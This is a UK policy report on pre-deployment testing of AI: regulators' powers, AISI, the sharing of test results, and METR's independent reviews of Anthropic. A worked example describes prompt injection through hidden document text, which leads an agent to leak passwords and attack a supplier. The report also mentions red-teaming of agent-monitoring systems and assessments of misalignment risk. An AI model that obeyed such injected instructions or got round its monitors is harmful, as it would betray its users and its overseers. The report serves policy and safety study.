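Ofcom has more resources for this work than most of the other regulators. Its online safety budget was about £90 million in 2025–26, and it said in 2025 that it had around 60 AI experts. These experts also work on broadcasting and telecoms, so not all of them are available to test online services.

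### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot if it searches several websites or databases, if users can share its output with each other on the service, or if it can generate pornography. A companion chatbot that talks to one person at a time, using only its own model, can therefore fall outside the Act. Adding web search could bring it within the Act, even if the conversations that worried parents did not change.

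The government announced in early 2026 that it would bring AI chatbots under the Act. Regulation Tomorrow reported that the FCA welcomed the plan in its reply to the Treasury Committee. Until the change takes effect, a one-to-one chatbot of this kind remains outside Ofcom's assessment duties.

Even then, a duty limited to illegal content would leave out much of what can go wrong. Telling someone with chest pains to go to bed is dangerous, but it is not illegal content. To cover that failure, a law would have to require developers to test for harmful advice too.

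### Testing models for child abuse images

Until recently, a tester who asked a model for an indecent image of a child could have committed a crime if the model produced one. Making such an image is an offence, even if it is a realistic image generated by a computer. Testers could check whether a model would make sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children, but they had to guess whether it would combine the two.

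In November 2025 ministers proposed an exemption for authorised testers, which is now part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. It lets ministers authorise bodies such as AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed. The exemption also covers tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent. The foundation recorded 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024.

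The Act leaves ministers to set out in regulations who may run these tests and under what conditions, and nobody can safely rely on the exemption until they do. Sensible conditions would include isolated computers, prompt deletion of the images and support for the staff who view them.

The exemption allows testing but does not require it. The children's charity NSPCC argued in 2025 that developers should have a duty to test. A duty would be most useful for open-weight image models, whose release cannot be undone. A pass mark would also be unusually easy to justify, since no legitimate user needs a model that can produce even one such image.

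### Equality law in recruitment

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) enforces equality law in England, Scotland and Wales. It cannot require a private employer to test a recruitment tool before using it. If it suspects unlawful discrimination, it can investigate, demand evidence and require the employer to draw up a plan to put things right. It can also ask a court to stop someone who is likely to break equality law, so in theory it could block a biased tool before anyone used it. But to persuade the court, it would need evidence that only a test could provide.

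The EHRC also supports individual cases. It helped fund a claim by Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier who lost access to Uber Eats in 2021 after failed facial recognition checks. Uber settled the claim in 2024. The case helped other couriers by drawing attention to the problem, but it took years and began only after Manjang had lost work.

Most victims of a biased recruitment tool would find the bias hard to notice. Suppose a CV-sorting tool shortlists 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of equally qualified women. A shop with 40 applicants of each sex would shortlist 12 men and 8 women. The 95 per cent range for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favour of women to 29 in favour of men, so the shop could reasonably attribute the gap to chance. If the supplier combined the results from ten such shops, it would have 120 men and 80 women shortlisted out of 400 each, and a range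 of about 4 to 16 points in favour of men. An investigation of one employer could therefore miss a bias that is clear in the supplier's records. It would be better to test the tool at the supplier, ideally with sample CVs before the tool is sold.

The EHRC is poorly equipped to do this itself. Its budget stayed at about £17 million a year for most of the past decade while prices rose, and the FCA's budget is about 45 times as large. The EHRC has roughly 200 staff for all its work on equality and human rights.

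### Equality law in policing

Public bodies also have a duty to consider how their decisions affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal applied this duty to South Wales Police, which had been using live facial recognition to look for wanted people in crowds. The supplier had refused to disclose details of its training data because they were commercially confidential. The court held that the force had broken the law by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not have to find that the software was biased.

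The decision gives public bodies a strong reason to test such software before they use it. The National Physical Laboratory's later tests for the Welsh force and the Metropolitan Police provided the kind of evidence the court had found missing. The duty requires a public body to consider the evidence properly, but it does not set a maximum difference between error rates, and a force may still choose a less accurate setting. A private company selling the same software to shops has no equivalent duty.

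### Which powers apply before release

The table separates the powers by who judges the AI and when. Only the first two rows consistently involve testing before use. The next three can lead an organisation to run a test, but it may try to comply with a written assessment alone.

| Power | Who judges the AI | When |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of trading algorithms | The investment firm | Before use |
| Permission for banks' capital models | The PRA, using the bank's evidence | Before use |
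| Data protection impact assessment | The organisation; the ICO if it reports a high remaining risk | Before use |
| Public bodies' equality duty | The public body, with a possible court challenge | Before use and throughout |
| Online safety risk assessment | The company | Before a significant change, but up to three months after a new service starts |
| Test required by Ofcom | The company, with Ofcom watching | Usually after launch |
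| Expert reports and ICO audits | An independent expert or ICO staff | Possible before launch if the regulator knows about the system |
| EHRC investigation | The EHRC | When it suspects unlawful discrimination |

Several common uses of AI have no specialist regulator. Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that these included employment, recruitment, and the administration of benefits and tax. He added that education regulators had no explicit remit over how schools use technology. The ICO and the EHRC can act in all these fields, but only on matters that their own laws cover. For example, a recruitment tool that ranked applicants at random would treat men and women equally on average, so the EHRC would have little reason to investigate. Good candidates would still lose jobs, and no regulator is responsible for checking that the tool can identify them.

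The gap is different for frontier models. The ICO can examine how a developer used personal data in training, the FCA can question a bank that uses the finished model, and Ofcom can act if the model runs a service covered by the Online Safety Act. None of them can require a developer to show, before release, how much its model would help someone break into a power station's computers. AISI can test for this only if the developer agrees.

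## Running the central functions

The 2023 white paper gave central government the job of identifying gaps like these. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that a language model was unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in such a model could quickly affect every product adapted from it. It therefore proposed a set of "central functions", which a government team would carry out to support the regulators. Ministers left open whether an independent body should eventually take over these functions.

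### The seven functions and what became of them

The table uses the white paper's names for the functions. The third column comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's February 2024 response to its consultation. The last column gives the position after ministers abolished the department in July 2026.

| Function | Purpose | Built or promised by February 2024 | After July 2026 |
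|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, assessment and feedback | Find out whether the framework works and advise ministers | A monitoring plan, with consultation due that spring | No owner named |
| Support coherent implementation of the principles | Guide regulators, settle conflicts and find gaps in their powers | First guidance published; steering committee due that spring | No owner named |
| Cross-sectoral risk assessment | Keep a register of AI risks and clarify who deals with each | Team recruited; consultation on the register due that year | No owner named |
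| Support for innovators | Help companies with rules from several regulators, partly through sandboxes and testbeds | Pilot advice service due to open that spring | Business department (BIST) runs the AI Growth Lab |
| Education and awareness | Inform businesses and the public | A collection of testing and auditing methods published; introductory guide due that spring | No owner named |
| Horizon scanning | Spot new trends early | Part of the risk team's work | Partly covered by AISI, in the Cabinet Office |
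| Interoperability with international frameworks | Keep British rules compatible with those abroad | Agreements with the United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore | Prime Minister leads on the Manchester Compact |

The risk team was the most advanced of the central functions in early 2024. It included data scientists, engineers, economists and lawyers, and its register was meant to be a single list of AI risks for every regulator and department. The department asked 14 regulators to publish their approach to AI and an assessment of their own skills by the end of April. The number of its staff working on AI, including at AISI, grew from about 20 to more than 160 during 2023.

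The department created a £10 million fund for regulators instead of the pooled team of AI experts that most respondents to its consultation wanted, because regulators had told it that they needed tools and skills specific to their own fields. Split equally among the 14 regulators, the fund would have given each about £700,000, enough to employ a few specialists for a year or two.

Support for innovators was the only function that involved trying out products. It included sandboxes and testbeds, although the department preferred to start with tailored advice and consider a safe test environment later. These services were voluntary, and none of the seven functions would have required anyone to test a product before release. The central team's main job was to monitor how well the regulators worked as a group. Even if ministers had kept every promise, nobody at the centre would have been responsible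 for tracking a particular model into the products built on it.

The Cabinet Office's fact sheet on the reorganisation does not mention the risk register, the steering committee or the monitoring plan. These functions may have moved to BIST, which is now responsible for AI policy. In that case, the people in charge of listing AI risks work in a different department from the people who test for the most serious ones.

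Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, warned that the departments taking over DSIT's work might lack the capacity to give their new policy areas enough attention (*Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, Civil Service World, 2026). Three days later, she said ministers had still not confirmed which teams were going where (*Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup*, Civil Service World, 2026). Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, described responsibility for technology policy as scattered across government. Narayan wrote in September that ministers were still examining how existing institutions needed to respond to AI, so responsibilities may move again.

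Ministers could break up the central team so quickly because no law required it to exist. The Climate Change Committee, by contrast, has a statutory duty to report to Parliament on the government's progress, and ministers must reply. A similar duty to report on gaps in AI testing would survive a change of department.

### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Some regulators were already coordinating through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the ICO and Ofcom founded in 2020 and the FCA joined the following year. The forum shares research and tries to stop its members from giving conflicting advice. It has no legal powers, and the white paper acknowledged that it was not designed to carry out all the central functions.

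The forum's government-funded AI and Digital Hub opened as a one-year pilot in April 2024. A company with a new product could ask the Hub a question that concerned at least two of the four regulators and get a single informal answer, which saved it from reconciling separate replies. The forum published anonymised versions of the answers so that other companies could use them. The Hub gave advice on the law but did not test anything, and the quality of its advice depended on how well the company described its own product.

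The forum's membership limits what it can coordinate. A bank with a question about lending and personal data would find both of its regulators there. The maker of a triage tool would find the ICO but not the MHRA, and neither company would find the EHRC. Adding those two bodies would improve the forum with little effort and no legislation.

### The Regulatory Innovation Office and the AI Growth Lab

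The Labour government set up the Regulatory Innovation Office in October 2024 to get new technologies through regulation faster. It started with four fields, including AI in health care and autonomous technology such as drones. The office could press regulators to remove delays but could not overrule them. It might help with testing if, for example, two regulators wanted the same evidence in different formats. However, its purpose was to find rules that slow products down, which does not cover products that no rule requires anyone to test. The July 2026 fact sheet does not mention the office.

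Ministers made a more ambitious proposal in DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a call for evidence on a sandbox that would modify regulations for the AI products those regulations were holding back. According to RPC's *UK proposes AI Growth Lab*, either the government would run a single lab covering all sectors or regulators would run their own. In the House of Lords in March 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Earl Russell asked whether safety obligations would be among the rules that the Lab could never modify. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, replied that the Lab would have safeguards (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

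Modifying regulations in this way requires new legislation. A government answer published by UK Parliament links the Lab to the planned Regulating for Growth Bill, which was in the King's Speech in May. *New regulatory sandbox powers* (Privacy Laws & Business) reports that the Bill would allow sandboxes across the economy. *UK sets out Bill to speed AI regulation & sandboxes* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that it would also let departments revise or repeal regulations they considered outdated.

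The Lab that ministers launched in June 2026 only gives advice, and only on legal services. The UK government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* names the ICO and three legal regulators as its advisers and confirms that participants must still meet every existing requirement. Participants get no money and no promise that regulators won't act against them, according to the UK government's *AI Growth Lab* listing. MLex's *Legal services providers get UK govt advisory sandbox for AI deployment* (2026) reports that the first group will have 10 to 12 participants, who can stay for up to nine months. Applications closed on 27 September, so full results are unlikely before the middle of 2027.

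The Lab could still be useful to a testing regime, because one of its aims is to establish what good oversight of AI looks like when several regulators are involved. But it depends on companies applying for help with rules, and a company whose product faces none has little reason to apply.

### One model in three products

Suppose an American company trains a general-purpose model called Heron and sells access to it. Three British companies use it:

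- A medical software company sells hospitals a tool that ranks emergency patients by reading their descriptions of their symptoms.
- A bank builds a lending assistant that reads applicants' documents and recommends whether to lend.
- A software firm sells an agent that logs in to a customer's network and repairs faults. Its first customer is a food wholesaler.

Heron has two weaknesses that its developer has not noticed. It sometimes follows instructions hidden in a document, such as white text on a white page. It also treats a problem as less serious when the person describing it writes in imperfect English.

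Under present law, events would go roughly like this:

1. **The developer finishes Heron.** No British law requires it to look for either weakness. If the developer agrees, AISI tests how well Heron can hack and how easily someone can misuse it. AISI might discover the hidden-text weakness in the process, but it would have little reason to compare patients' grammar. It reports what it finds to the developer.
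2. **The medical company prepares the triage tool.** If it can justify calling the tool a Class I device, nobody outside the company has to assess it. Otherwise, an approved body reviews its evidence first. NHS standards also require the company and the hospital to assess clinical risks, and the hospital has to consider data protection and equality.
3. **The bank checks its assistant.** Staff who did not build it examine its recommendations, and the bank assesses the risks to applicants' data. The FCA may see nothing before launch unless the bank has volunteered for AI Live Testing.
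4. **The software firm sells its agent.** It needs nobody's approval. The wholesaler may have to carry out a data protection assessment, because the agent can read staff emails. Any other testing depends on what the wholesaler asks for in the contract.
5. **The developer updates Heron.** All three products may change on the same day. If the triage tool has an approved body, the medical company has to consider whether it needs fresh approval. The bank has to rely on its own procedures, and the wholesaler might not even know that anything has changed.

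The table shows who would test for each fault before the products came into use.

| Possible fault | Triage tool | Lending assistant | Network agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor accuracy at its job | The company; an approved body reviews the evidence if the tool is above Class I | The bank | The software firm, if it chooses |
| Worse results for people who write imperfect English | The company and the hospital, if they think of it | The bank, if it thinks of it | Probably nobody |
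| Misuse of personal data | The hospital | The bank | The wholesaler |
| Obeying hidden instructions | Only if the company thinks of it | Only if the bank thinks of it | Only if the software firm thinks of it |
| Ability to break into other networks | AISI, on the model alone and by agreement | AISI, on the model alone and by agreement | AISI, on the model alone and by agreement |

### What three separate tests would miss

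The medical company and the bank would both test for unfair treatment, using different cases. Some of this repetition is worthwhile. A hospital needs to know whether the tool misses more emergencies among people with imperfect English, while a bank needs to know whether its assistant rejects more applicants from this group who would have repaid. In the white paper, the government expected and encouraged regulators to differ in this way. But the two companies would also each pay to discover the same thing about Heron, and neither could tell whether the fault lay in the model or in its own additions.

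Testing separately also makes rare faults easier to miss. Suppose one in every 1,000 documents of a certain kind triggers the hidden-text weakness, and each of the three companies tests 500 such documents. If the tests are independent, each company has a 39 per cent chance of seeing the fault:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

The chance that at least one of the three companies sees the fault is 78 per cent, but the chance that all three do is only 6 per cent. So about 72 per cent of the time, at least one company would know about a fault that another had missed. Present law does not ensure that the bank would tell the hospital.

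Some faults would go untested even if all three companies were careful. An email with hidden instructions could make the agent send out the wholesaler's passwords. The agent could then use Heron's hacking ability to attack one of the wholesaler's suppliers, which had never agreed to use the agent. AISI might know that the model could carry out such an attack, and the software firm might know how much access the agent had, but neither would see the whole danger without the other's information.

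Nobody would have to test what happens if Heron stops working everywhere at once, either. The bank could probably delay its loan decisions for a day, but within an hour an emergency department that had reduced its triage staff would be struggling to triage patients.

### The information that would have to move

To deal with these faults, the companies and public bodies would need to exchange at least four things:

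- **A list of products and models.** The MHRA would need to know that the triage tool runs on Heron, and which version. The white paper suggested that the law might require reports on models above a certain size, which would have provided a list of models but not of the products using them.
- **Test results in a usable form.** A warning from AISI that Heron is "vulnerable to injection" would mean little to a hospital. A set of 200 sample documents with hidden instructions would let the medical company test its own tool that afternoon.
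- **Reports of faults.** A strange loan recommendation looks like a small mistake until somebody learns that the triage tool made a similar one.
- **Notice of changes.** Every company that uses Heron would need to hear about a new version early enough to repeat its most important tests.

Confidentiality law could delay a warning from the FCA to the MHRA about a fault in a shared model. It can be a crime for FCA staff to disclose confidential information about a firm, except for purposes that the law permits. The rule protects banks that speak openly to their regulator. Parliament could create a specific exception for faults in shared models and let the FCA describe the fault without naming the bank.

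### Three ways to organise the work

Government could rebuild the white paper's network, turn AISI into a laboratory for all the regulators, or create a single AI regulator. On the example, the three arrangements would work like this:

| | Network of regulators | AISI as shared laboratory | Single AI regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks for weaknesses in Heron | Each company separately, and AISI by agreement | AISI, once for everyone | The new regulator |
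| Who decides whether the triage tool is good enough | The company or an approved body, under the MHRA's rules | The same, with AISI's results | The new regulator, probably alongside the MHRA |
| Who is responsible for the agent | Nobody until ministers fill the gap | Nobody, though AISI can warn people | The new regulator |
| New law needed | Little, unless the central functions become statutory | A right of access and rules on sharing results | A full Act |

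### The case for the network

The best argument for the network is that deciding whether a product is safe enough requires knowledge of its field. A person with chest pain who waits too long may die, while a person with a sprained ankle who is seen too early only delays someone else. A medical regulator knows how to weigh those errors, but that knowledge does not help in judging a loan. Nearly everyone who answered the consultation question on this agreed that existing regulators were best placed to apply the principles. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee came to a similar view in May 2024 (*We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*).

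The network also allows one regulator to catch problems that another misses. If the triage tool passes under the MHRA's rules, the ICO or the EHRC may still notice that it treats some patients worse. Because the regulators already exist, ministers could strengthen the arrangement within months by extending the cooperation forum and reviving the risk register.

The network's weakness is that it has no one to act on a problem outside every regulator's remit. Under the white paper's plan, the risk team would have noticed that no regulator covered the agent and suggested changing a regulator's remit. Ministers would then have had to agree, find parliamentary time and pass a law, while the software firm went on selling the agent. The network also relies on regulators volunteering information to a team that cannot demand it, and a busy regulator will usually put its own legal duties first.

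### The case for AISI as a shared laboratory

AISI already has a large group of people who know how to make advanced models fail, which most regulators would struggle to build. It could test Heron once and give the results to the MHRA, the FCA and the ICO. The medical company would then test how its tool ranks patients without also having to investigate the whole model. This is close to the pool of experts that most respondents wanted in 2023, except that AISI now exists and has three years of experience. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that AISI's access to talent needs protecting. One well-known laboratory is likely to attract better specialists than 14 small teams.

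AISI could not test every product itself. Suppose a thorough product test takes four people three weeks. If AISI's roughly 100 technical staff did nothing else for 44 weeks a year, they could complete about 370 tests. American regulators had authorised more than 1,000 AI products by 2025 in the field of medical devices alone. AISI would therefore do better to test widely used models, write test methods for product companies to use, and investigate a few products that worried regulators.

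AISI also lacks the patient records and loan histories needed to judge the triage tool or the lending assistant. A regulator with few AI staff might still treat a good result from AISI as proof that a product was safe, even though AISI had never tested it. AISI would need to state with each result what its testers had left out.

Priorities would also conflict. AISI sits next to the Prime Minister's office and concentrates on security threats. If a new model appeared to be dangerously good at hacking, the EHRC's request for a test of job applications would probably have to wait. Ministers could protect part of the budget for regulators' requests, but they would be tempted to take it back in an emergency. A flawed test from a shared laboratory would also mislead every regulator that relied on it.

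All of this also depends on a legal right of access, because without one, Heron's developer could refuse to cooperate and AISI would have nothing to share.

### The case for a single AI regulator

A single regulator would be responsible for Heron and all three products. It could require the developer to provide access, order the software firm to test the agent, and warn the hospital when the bank reported a fault. If the hidden-text weakness proved serious, the regulator could tell all three companies to switch off the affected features on the same day. Victims and companies would also know whom to ask. This is the only one of the three arrangements that covers the agent from the start.

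But a general AI regulator would still have to decide whether a medical triage tool is good enough, and would need to hire medical experts or ask the MHRA. If both bodies could refuse approval, the company making the tool would need two approvals and might get contradictory instructions. If the new body took over completely, the MHRA would regulate a scanner while the new body regulated the software that reads its images, which would make faults in the combination hard to deal with.

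The new body would also need a legal definition of AI. A broad definition would cover spam filters and stock-control software, while companies could avoid a narrow one by changing their methods. Lawyers would spend years arguing about the boundary, as they already do over what counts as a medical device.

Setting up the regulator would take time as well. The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, but its first main safety duties became enforceable only in March 2025, even though Ofcom, which enforces them, was an established regulator that had prepared for the role. A new organisation would first have to find a building, a chief executive and several hundred staff, and the best candidates already work for AISI or the companies it would regulate.

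Some of these difficulties would disappear if the new regulator covered only frontier models, as the business committee proposes, because the MHRA and the FCA would continue to regulate their own sectors' products. The new regulator could require Heron's developer to admit AISI's testers, pass the results to the sector regulators and give notice of new versions. AISI would do the technical work, and the MHRA would still decide how many missed emergencies are too many. This combination looks better than any of the three arrangements alone, provided that the law specifies who must send what to whom.

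The frontier regulator would still cover only part of the agent. It could deal with Heron's ability to hack, but if the agent deleted the wholesaler's stock records through a bad repair, the fault might lie entirely in the software firm's own code. Parliament would have to make a regulator responsible for agents that can change or delete a customer's data, or decide openly to leave that risk to contracts and the courts.

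## Finding testers and paying for them

A legal power to require tests is of little use without people who can run them. Those people could work for the developer, a private auditor, an approved body, a government laboratory such as AISI, or the regulator itself.

| Tester | Independence | Skill | Access | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Lowest, because it profits from a pass | Usually the best knowledge of its own product | Complete | Fastest, since it can start during training |
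| Private auditor | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Varies, and few can test frontier models | Whatever the contract allows | Fast once both sides have signed |
| Approved body | Moderate: the state supervises it, but the developer pays | Good on defined products, little experience of frontier models | A legal right to evidence, mostly documents | Slow, sometimes a year or more |
| Government laboratory | High towards companies, lower towards ministers | High on frontier models, lower on medicine or lending | In Britain, only by agreement | Days or weeks, if the model arrives in time |
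| Regulator | High | Knows its field but has few AI specialists | Strong legal powers within its field | Slow until it has built a team |

A sensible regime will make the developer test first, because the developer can fix faults most cheaply while it is still building the product. It is harder to decide who should check the developer's work, and whether they should only read its results or also run their own tests.

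### Self-assessment and notified bodies in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, the developers of most high-risk systems will assess their own compliance. The maker of the CV-sorting tool will have to check its technical documents and quality controls against the Act, sign a declaration that the tool complies, and put the CE mark on it, but it won't have to show the tool to anyone outside the company before it goes on sale.

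Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the main exception among the listed uses. Developers can assess these systems themselves only if they have fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise a notified body must do the assessment, or a public authority if the system is for police, immigration or asylum officials. AI in regulated products follows the procedure that already exists for the product. A notified body that assesses a scan-reading tool as a medical device will therefore check it against the AI Act as well.

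Notified bodies start by reviewing the developer's documents. If the developer's tests don't satisfy them, they must run their own, and as a last resort they can demand access to the model's parameters. In principle, this gives them more access to a model than AISI has.

It is unclear how many bodies are ready to do this. A company cannot become a notified body until its country has an authority to designate it. EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name that authority and another to supervise the market. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, only 9 of the 27 had named both by 17 June 2026. Another 12 had made some progress, such as proposing a law, and 6 had named neither.

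Judging by medical devices, a mature system may need dozens of assessment bodies. The EU had 53 notified bodies for medical devices and diagnostic tests when the Austrian National Public Health Institute (2026) surveyed them all. The EU adopted its current rules for these products in 2017, but later gave the makers of many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply, partly because there were too few bodies to assess everything in time.

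Britain would create the same bottleneck if it required outside assessment of every high-risk system from a single date. It could instead begin with products that can kill, such as triage software that manufacturers now declare to be Class I, and add others as approved bodies hire more staff.

### METR's review of a risk report

METR, an American evaluator, has worked with Anthropic under several arrangements. In an August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight".

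The reviewers could judge whether the evidence in the report supported its conclusion. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. A more capable model could therefore remove the main reason for reassurance. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have believed, which is a good reason to let reviewers see internal documents.

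They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Someone who works from a single document also cannot tell which bad results its writers left out. Finding them would require searching the company's records or running new tests.

Anthropic could veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks. A veto is still a bad rule, because a company that blocked the three most critical of ten reviews would look safer than it was. A law could let developers ask for specific secrets to be removed without letting them stop publication.

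### Better access and redacted evidence

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six people received company hardware, a place to work and almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analyses.

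METR published two studies on 5 November that drew on extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

The other study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI.

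Readers can check little of the second study, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. But much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. METR published the October review without redactions, but had seen much less material for it.

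Anthropic refused to show the Commons business committee this report in full. In the letter of refusal, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne replied that her reasoning reinforced concerns that developers were putting competition before public safety.

This secrecy has a safety reason as well as a commercial one, because publishing methods that speed up AI research could make that research more dangerous. But MPs could read the report in confidence, just as members of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee already read secret material under the Official Secrets Act. Or a few AISI researchers could read the unredacted report and tell the business committee whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

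### What small teams can find

A small team can find serious faults quickly if it has the right access. METR's *Updates* page describes an exercise in which one employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026 another METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. They put in six weeks of work between them and also found new vulnerabilities.

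Measuring what a model can do is harder to finish quickly. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit to its abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not establish a limit. METR would have had to write more hard tasks to find one through testing alone. It relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic to conclude that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

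Testing budgets have to cover writing new tests as well as running old ones, because a laboratory that spends all its time testing the current model will have no tests difficult enough for the next one.

### Independence without legal powers

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR cannot do the job of a bank supervisor, a comparison that Anthropic's chief executive had made. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of them. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which they would otherwise sell. Gyges also pointed out that METR had about 35 employees while Anthropic had thousands, and that Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time.

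METR's published criticisms are evidence that these ties have not silenced it. It also has other sources of money, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A more serious problem is that Anthropic could withdraw access because of METR's next review, and METR would have no legal remedy. Parliament could solve this for a British tester by giving it a statutory right of access. It could also require developers to supply computing power for official tests, so that testers did not have to rely on developers to volunteer it.

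Even an independent auditor needs a standard to audit against. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) compared AI companies' current claims with what an auditor would need. (Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.) Accountants can check a company's figures against agreed accounting rules, but researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control, and companies' claims about this are mostly too vague to prove or disprove.

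Cotra concluded that outside investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge the investigators too, and a company would find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly one. The argument is strong for frontier models but weaker for scan-reading tools, whose errors are easy to count.

### Auditors inside companies in California

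California is trying to create a market of outside testers by law. In September 2026 its governor signed legislation that covers independent organisations that assess AI and provides for a state registry of auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The governor's office said the legislation set the first American standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

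California lawmakers proposed a stricter law, the Assure Act, on 7 December. It would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development, according to Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. It would also let state officials halt a model's training in an emergency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026).

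An auditor who works inside a company all year would have more than the few weeks before a launch to do the work. They could watch a model during training, notice when staff used it internally, and see tests that the company later chose not to disclose. But after a year in the same office, they may come to think like the people they audit. The state could reduce this risk by choosing the auditors itself and moving them between companies every year or two.

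The bill may also conflict with federal law. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a draft Great American AI Act, not yet introduced in Congress, that would override state laws on model development for three years.

If the bill passes, Britain could accept a Californian auditor's report on the same terms as an American government test. It would then have to test only for what Californian law does not cover.

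### What Britain has spent

The British government has put far more money into testing frontier models than into helping regulators with AI. In February 2024 it announced £10 million to "jumpstart" regulators' AI capabilities (Tarran, 2024, *£10m for UK regulators to 'jumpstart' AI capabilities*). The word "jumpstart" suggests a one-off payment rather than an annual budget. Days earlier, a House of Lords committee had called the government "too slow" to give regulators what they needed. In May 2024 the Commons science committee judged the £10 million clearly insufficient, especially compared with what leading AI developers earned in Britain.

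AISI reported funding of £66 million a year in mid-2026, and Metreweli put it at £80 million a year in December. On her figure, AISI receives eight times as much each year as all the regulators were to share from that fund. In October 2026 there were also reports of an extra £120 million for AISI, but it is unclear how many years this would cover. Spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year, or less if Metreweli's figure already includes part of it.

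The gap between these sums helps to explain why Britain has a respected laboratory for frontier models but no comparable one for medical or recruitment software. The sums do not measure Britain's spending on pre-deployment testing, however, because AISI also pays for research and regulators' ordinary budgets cover some AI work.

### Pay, computing power and security

Testing bodies and AI developers recruit from the same small group of people. AISI advertised salaries of up to about £145,000 in 2025, which is high for the civil service, but a senior researcher at a leading developer can earn several times as much, often partly in shares. AISI can also attract people with early access to models from competing companies and a chance to influence policy, but a regulator hiring one specialist to check recruitment software has less to offer.

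Staff who leave take useful knowledge with them, including details of secret tests. A tester who hopes to work for a developer next year may also hesitate to criticise it this year. A rule against moving directly to a company one has tested would help with both problems. However, a longer ban would deter more applicants, so the employer might have to pay former testers during part of the ban.

Testing AI agents can also take a lot of computing power. Suppose a laboratory gives a model 20 attempts at each of 100 long tasks and pays £50 for computing power per attempt. One round of tests would cost £100,000, and the laboratory may need a second round for the final version. If the developer provides the computing power for free, it should not be able to decide when the testers have used enough.

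Outside testers also need security. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a digital key in March and ran up substantial charges for using public models. In May, attackers searched METR's systems for weaknesses and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it increased its spending on security. A small auditor holding several developers' secrets would be an attractive target, so the price of a test should include the cost of protecting them.

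### Fees, levies and shared staff

The simplest way to pay for a test is to charge the company that wants approval, as approved bodies already do, since that company will profit from the product. But if the company can choose its tester, testers have a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage investments and could switch agencies. The agencies gave top ratings to many investments that later failed. A regulator could remove this incentive by collecting the fee and assigning the tester itself.

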